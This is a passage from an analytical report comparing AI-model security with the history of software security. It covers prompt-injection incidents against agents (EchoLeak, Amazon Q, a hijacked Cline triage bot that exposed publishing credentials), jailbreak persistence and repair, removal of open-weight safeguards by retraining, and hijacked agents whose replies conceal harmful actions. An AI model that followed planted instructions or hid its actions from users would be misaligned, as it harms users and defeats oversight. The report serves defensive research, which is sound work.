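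Human approval only works if the agent asks for it when it should. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to ask for the user's consent, and tested it on workplace tasks with confusing instructions and permissions rather than planted attacks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, but data leaks only from 14.1% to 8.8%. For Astra, transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while leaks barely changed, from 4.3% to 4.5%. An agent can leak private data during a step that looks routine, whereas a purchase is an obvious time to ask for consent.

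This policy also depends on the model to follow it. An injection that gets an agent to send money might also get it to skip asking first. Approval is safer if separate software pauses every payment and shows the user the actual amount and recipient, because a hijacked model then can't skip the approval or misdescribe the payment.

### Injections outside the tests

Some injections in real use have been more embarrassing than harmful. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers from 14 institutions. Like the hidden line in David C's imaginary CV, they were meant to make AI systems give favorable reviews. It is hard to tell whether they changed any.

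Other cases involve serious flaws that no attacker is known to have used. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. An attacker could make Copilot leak internal data by sending an employee one email, even if the employee didn't click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is strong evidence that a widely used product could be attacked this way, but it isn't evidence that such attacks caused any losses.

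The following month, an intruder got instructions into a released version of Amazon's coding assistant, Q, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon withdrew the version and said no customer resources had been harmed. Because the instructions were in the product's own code rather than in a document the agent read, a filter on incoming material might not have caught them. Least privilege would still have limited any damage.

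A case from February 2026 involved Cline, a coding agent whose developers used an AI system to sort problem reports posted on its public project page. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an instruction planted in a report could hijack this system and open a route to the credentials used to publish Cline. According to Khan, someone else noticed the test attack and used it against Cline. An unauthorized version of Cline then appeared, and users downloaded it about 4,000 times before its removal. It installed another program, OpenClaw, on their computers.

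OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source agent, so the direct damage seems to have been small. With the same access, the attacker could have installed software that steals passwords. The injection took one short text, and it was valuable because the hijacked system could access credentials.

### Why confirmed harm is rare

Confirmed losses are few compared with the thousands of successful attacks in competitions. Strong defenses can't be the main reason there were so few in 2025, because participants broke most agents that year within 10 to 100 attempts per task. Defenses may explain more of the low number in 2026, at least for products that combine a resistant model with monitors and limits on its actions.

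Weak incentives probably explain much of why real attacks have been rare. Attackers have little reason to use prompt injection unless it pays better than an ordinary scam, and until recently few agents could move money or publish software without a person's approval. Real attackers also have to guess which tools an agent has and what it is working on, while contestants were told both in advance. If weak incentives are the main explanation, attacks should become more common as agents gain more valuable permissions, even if the models resist them better. The Cline case fits this prediction, because the attacker chose a target with access to thousands of computers.

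SQL injection shows that a type of attack can be rare at first and become common later. David C notes that it was first described in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases that few of them had protected. He warns that prompt injection could follow the same course if developers add language models to most applications without planning for such attacks.

Some attacks must go undetected, though nobody knows how many. A hijacked agent acts through its user's account, so its actions can look legitimate. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users tend to read only an agent's final reply, and that the full record of its actions is usually too long to check. In their competition, about half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmful actions came with a reply that met the concealment conditions. A victim would eventually notice a large missing payment, even without learning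 the cause, but might never notice that a document had been copied. The low count is therefore stronger evidence that large thefts through injection are rare than that leaks are rare.

Developers hold the logs, so they could narrow this uncertainty by publishing how many planted instructions their monitors catch in real traffic and how many they later find the monitors missed. Researchers could also run decoy agents with false credentials, as VulnCheck did with decoy medical systems, and record who tries to hijack them. If someone tried to use one of those credentials, researchers would know that an injection had succeeded, even if the agent's reply had concealed it.

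## What the software record predicts for models and agents

The comparison with SQL injection assumes that attacks on AI systems will develop the way attacks on ordinary software did. Six properties of software security affect how likely that is. The table compares them with the closest evidence on hosted models, which run on the developer's servers.

| | Ordinary software | Hosted AI models |
|---|---|---|
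| Supply of flaws | Reports of old OpenBSD flaws fell by half in about four years, but new code keeps adding flaws | Of one collection of known jailbreaks, 130, 91 and 11 worked on three successive Claude models |
| Rediscovery | 5.76% a year for one private stock of exploits | Nobody has measured a rate |
| Speed of repair | Organizations fix half of affected machines within about a month of a patch | One business day in one case, under three weeks in another |
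| Whether one repair covers related attacks | Rarely, except for changes such as a memory-safe language | In one experiment, the success of altered attacks fell more than 15-fold |
| Whether repairs survive the next version | About a fifth of releases contain an already public flaw on their first day | Some known jailbreaks work on a new model on its first day |
| Whether the defender can watch failed attempts | Rarely, because attackers can practice on their own copy | Usually, because attempts pass through the developer's servers |

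### Old attacks stop working, but new ones appear

The jailbreak counts come from Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*. Hall writes for 0DIN, an AI bug bounty program that tests each new model against every jailbreak in its collection. The number that worked fell from 130 on Claude Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is too low because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after its release, which cut the test short, but the tests of the other two models were complete. *JailMeter* (2026) found a similar decline when it tried 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. It also found that some small models resisted only because they couldn't follow the jailbreak's complicated instructions, so a low success rate doesn't always mean a model has good safeguards.

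These results resemble the decline in OpenBSD's old flaws, because both follow a fixed set of weaknesses. They don't show that new jailbreaks are running out. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that when AISI tested the launch version of Fable 5, it took a few hours to develop a new jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

The pattern in software therefore seems to hold for models and agents too, but known attacks on hosted models probably lose their value sooner. Attackers still exploit software flaws from 2017 because some owners never install the patch, but nobody can keep using an old version of a hosted model after its developer withdraws it.

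The rediscovery rate is harder to apply to AI models. Researchers at Amazon and several other companies jailbroke Fable 5 within days of its release, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. This suggests that many people look for weaknesses in a new model at once, but not that they find the same ones. In software, two people have found the same flaw if they report the same mistake in the code. It is more useful to treat two jailbreaks as the same if a single repair stops both. Developers could measure this by counting how many new reports are of attacks that an earlier repair already blocks. Without such a count, there is no good reason to apply the software rediscovery rate of 5.76% to jailbreaks.

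### Repairs are faster but less exact

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the agent's user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the problem within one business day.

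OpenAI's fix took one business day, far less than the month organizations take to patch half of their machines, mainly because OpenAI could change the product for everyone at once. But that day is counted from CAISI's report of the attack, so it excludes the time the flaws went unnoticed. OpenAI also needed to break only one link in the attack chain, and ordinary software flaws may have been the easiest part to repair.

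On June 12, 2026, the US government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and restored access on July 1.

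The new filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Correcting a memory error usually takes nothing away from honest users, but making a filter stricter usually blocks some legitimate requests, because they can look almost the same as harmful ones. Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do. CNAS notes that the company didn't fix it immediately. The time to repair a jailbreak can therefore include a dispute about whether it needs repair.

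Anthropic also considers software vulnerabilities generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Its draft scale for rating jailbreak severity allows for some that exploit a basic ability of the model and will take a long time to fix, so two quick repairs don't establish that most repairs are quick.

A repair is worth more if it also stops related attacks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. They used a language model to write up to 1,000 variations on each kind and trained an input filter on them. The filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions absent from its training data by a factor of more than 15. It blocked few additional harmless requests.

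This is much better than blocking one wording at a time, but the researchers chose the alterations in advance, and an attacker who studied the new filter might do better. The researchers also assumed that the developer would notice successful jailbreaks, and they used models from 2024. In AISI's later work on GPT-5.6, OpenAI blocked each reported jailbreak, yet AISI still expected to find similar ones.

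A repair that covers a family of attacks only some of the time can still be useful. Majumdar and Chavan show that the chance of clearing a family in a round of testing is the chance of discovering it times the chance that the repair works. If half the repairs work, clearing a family takes about twice as many rounds on average as it would if every repair worked, provided the failed repairs don't undo earlier protection.

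Later versions can undo protection, however, if a developer retrains the model, adds a tool or deliberately loosens a filter. Anthropic adjusted the safeguards of Fable 5.1 to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 had at launch. This made the model more useful, but such a change can also let an old attack through again. The 11 jailbreaks that worked immediately on Fable 5 show that some weaknesses carry over to new models. Hall doesn't report which of the 11 Anthropic had previously fixed, so we can't tell from them how often repairs fail.

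The largest difference from ordinary software is probably that the developer can watch people attempt attacks, whereas someone can look for flaws in a browser unobserved on a private computer. Late in AISI's 2025 tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but it expects that its monitoring would flag a real attacker during this work and eventually lead to a ban. The attacker could open another account, but would lose time and risk revealing the method.

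### How many weaknesses stay open

The speed of repair matters so much because it affects how many weaknesses are open at once. Suppose a product gains b new weaknesses a year and each stays open for T years on average. If both numbers hold steady, about bT weaknesses are open at any time. Similarly, if 100 people enter a shop each hour and each stays for six minutes, about 10 customers are inside at any time.

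Nobody has counted how many weaknesses an AI model gains in a year, so the inputs here are illustrative. Suppose a model gains 100 a year. If they last 6.9 years on average, the mean life RAND estimated for one group's secret exploits, about 690 are open at any time. If they last a month, about 8 are open, and an attacker would have to search about 83 times as long to find one, assuming all weaknesses are equally hard to find.

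If the developer releases new versions twice as often and each adds as many weaknesses as before, the totals double to 1,380 and about 17. The developer would have to halve the average life of a weakness to keep the totals the same. Frequent releases might help with this if each new version removes some old weaknesses.

The average life can hide a few weaknesses that last for years. Suppose monitoring catches 90 of the 100 new weaknesses each year and the developer fixes them in a month, but the other 10 last 6.9 years. About 77 weaknesses are then open at any time, including 69 that monitoring misses. Fixing the other 90 faster would hardly change the total. The developer needs better ways to find what its monitors miss, such as outside testers who don't rely on the same monitors.

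Failed repairs matter less if the developer notices them quickly. If one repair in five fails at some later update, each weakness opens 1.25 times on average. If repairs take a month, the number of open weaknesses rises only from about 8 to about 10. If nobody reruns the old tests, a reopened weakness could last much longer and become part of the hidden group.

### Open-weight models

A developer can't repair copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o because the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. In the stock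 model, T has no upper limit for these copies.

The owner of a copy can also switch off any filters that came with it and retrain the model to stop refusing. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They counted only tampering that left the model with at least nine-tenths of its original score on a test of general knowledge.

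Attacks could make all 21 models score above 0.74, including five with special protection against tampering. The protection that reduced the worst score most, by 0.12, had cut the model's score on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Separate early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters suggest that larger models are no safer.

Designers of protections against hostile retraining often report that their methods withstand thousands of training steps. According to Casper and colleagues, independent testers have found that the best withstand only several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. That estimate excludes the work of collecting training examples, which may or may not be a serious obstacle.

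Removing dangerous knowledge after training hasn't worked much better. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that leading methods mostly hide the knowledge, and that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples can bring it back.

The most durable safeguard so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes several 6.9-billion-parameter models that were trained without text on certain biological dangers and resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text. Casper and colleagues note that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. But a model trained this way can still answer dangerous questions if the user supplies a textbook or scientific paper that contains the answer. The results also seem to depend on how developers filter the data, since one attempt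 with gpt-oss had little effect.

By late 2026, the evidence was still mixed. In October, AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective but might not survive retraining. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse of such models but doesn't prevent it, and that language models can help people remove the safeguards. Many open-weight developers also do little to make their models refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 open and closed models. The most cautious model refused almost all dangerous biology questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

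How much this matters depends on how capable open-weight models are. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on short cybersecurity tasks, and got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in longer simulated attacks on computer networks. It therefore trailed closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open-weight models AISI tested from most of 2025. CAISI similarly rated GLM-5.2's overall abilities as close to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

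Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

Open-weight models may not keep catching up with closed models this quickly. AISI notes that two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances, and that its results don't show whether open-weight models will match them as quickly. In July, AISI and CAISI found that a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading US closed models on cybersecurity.

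The delay also affects how much a jailbreak of a closed model is worth. Anthropic's severity scale rates a jailbreak by what it adds to the tools attackers already have. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else found it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw. The rating also falls when an open-weight model catches up with the closed one.

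### Predictions for four kinds of system

Developers of hosted models have better prospects in heavily guarded domains, such as biological weapons, than the software record suggests. They can monitor attempted attacks, fix the model for every user at once and block many related attacks without turning away many legitimate users. If they keep investing and rerun old attacks on every new version, skilled outsiders should need more time to find a universal jailbreak with each generation, though they will probably still find some. The time AISI needed to find one had risen from minutes to hours, but Davies thinks developers are a long way from stopping dedicated attackers and expects attacks to become more complex.

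This prediction would be wrong if equally skilled testers, using the best current tools, needed no more time over three successive generations of a developer's leading model. The comparison would be fair only if the testers had ordinary access and the models refused legitimate requests about equally often.

In other domains, hosted models will probably improve more unevenly. Cybersecurity is the clearest example, because harmful and legitimate requests overlap. Anthropic's filters are meant to block the creation of exploits but allow people to find flaws that other tools can also find. Wherever that line is drawn, some requests will be hard to classify. After about two days with Fable 5, AISI had extended its jailbreak to multi-step harmful tasks, but had not managed a complete long task. AISI warned that the testing was rushed and that these times don't measure how strong the safeguards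 are compared with those of other models.

If developers continue to allow most legitimate security work, copied jailbreaks should fail more often, but skilled attackers should still get single harmful answers within hours. Attackers should find long tasks harder to complete, because monitors can detect misuse at each step. The prediction about skilled attackers would be wrong if several skilled teams each spent 100 hours on a leading model without getting a harmful answer about phishing or hacking, and the model still helped legitimate users as readily as before.

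Agents that read untrusted material become vulnerable in new ways whenever developers connect them to new tools. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked because flaws that were harmless alone became dangerous when combined with a hijacked model. Training will probably keep reducing the share of prompt injections that succeed. But while the model receives instructions and data in the same form, an attacker who can adapt and try hundreds of times will probably still be able to hijack it in most situations. Until that changes, lasting protection will have to come from ordinary software that limits what the agent can do.

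An attacker trained after the agent's release could test this. Suppose it made 200 attempts in each of 100 realistic tasks against an agent with no outside limits on its actions. If it succeeded in fewer than five tasks, and the agent still did its normal work well, the agent's training would have achieved much more than predicted here.

Attackers are likely to keep their clearest advantage with open-weight models. Unless protection against tampering improves greatly, people will be able to remove each new model's refusals soon after its release, at a small fraction of the cost of training it. Adding knowledge that the model never learned will be harder than removing refusals, so filtering training data may delay biological misuse for longer than cyber misuse, where the dangerous skills are closely tied to ordinary programming.

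An open-weight model with leading abilities would be a strong counterexample if its safeguards survived a year of independent attempts to remove them, each given $10,000 of computing power. If no open-weight model matches GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity results within a year of Astra's release, then the recent gap of four to seven months was a poor guide to how long open-weight models take to catch up.

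### If attack and defense both become cheap

AI may soon automate much of the work of both attackers and defenders. In CAISI's test, ChatGPT Agent helped find its own flaws. Whether automation would favor attackers depends on whether defenders use it only to find weaknesses or also to repair them.

In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the attacker gives up when the defender's rate of discovery multiplied by its rate of repair reaches a threshold. Making attacks ten times cheaper raises the threshold tenfold. By the model's formula, if the attacker starts with a 50% chance of success, this change alone raises the chance to 84%. If the defender also discovers weaknesses ten times faster, the chance returns to 50%. If the defender also repairs them ten times faster, the attacker gives up.

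| Change | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% |
| Attacks become ten times cheaper | 84% |
| Discovery by the defender also becomes ten times faster | 50% |
| Repair also becomes ten times faster | 0%, because the attacker doesn't try |

Fast repair, however, does not deter an attacker who needs only one dangerous answer. For this attacker, the same reasoning gives a threshold only for how fast the defender finds weaknesses. If the cost of attack falls tenfold, the defender must therefore find them ten times faster to keep up. This is a reason for developers to search thoroughly for weaknesses before they release a model.

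Cheap automation should therefore help developers of hosted models more than other defenders of AI systems. They can run an automated attacker before release, train the model on the attacks it finds and repeat the process after each update. The advantage will be smaller in cybersecurity than in biology, because finding attacks faster doesn't make it easier to tell a defender's request from an attacker's. Automation will help protect agents only if companies also limit the agents' permissions, since otherwise attackers who can make more attempts will have more chances to get a rare injection through. Attackers can also automate the removal of safeguards from open-weight models, and the developer can't repair the copies they hold, however cheap repairs become.

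Developers can test this forecast for hosted models by publishing how much automated searching they did before each release and what outsiders found later. If a developer searches ten times as much before each release as before the previous one, and outsiders with similar tools still find universal jailbreaks just as quickly, cheap automation is not giving the defender the expected advantage.
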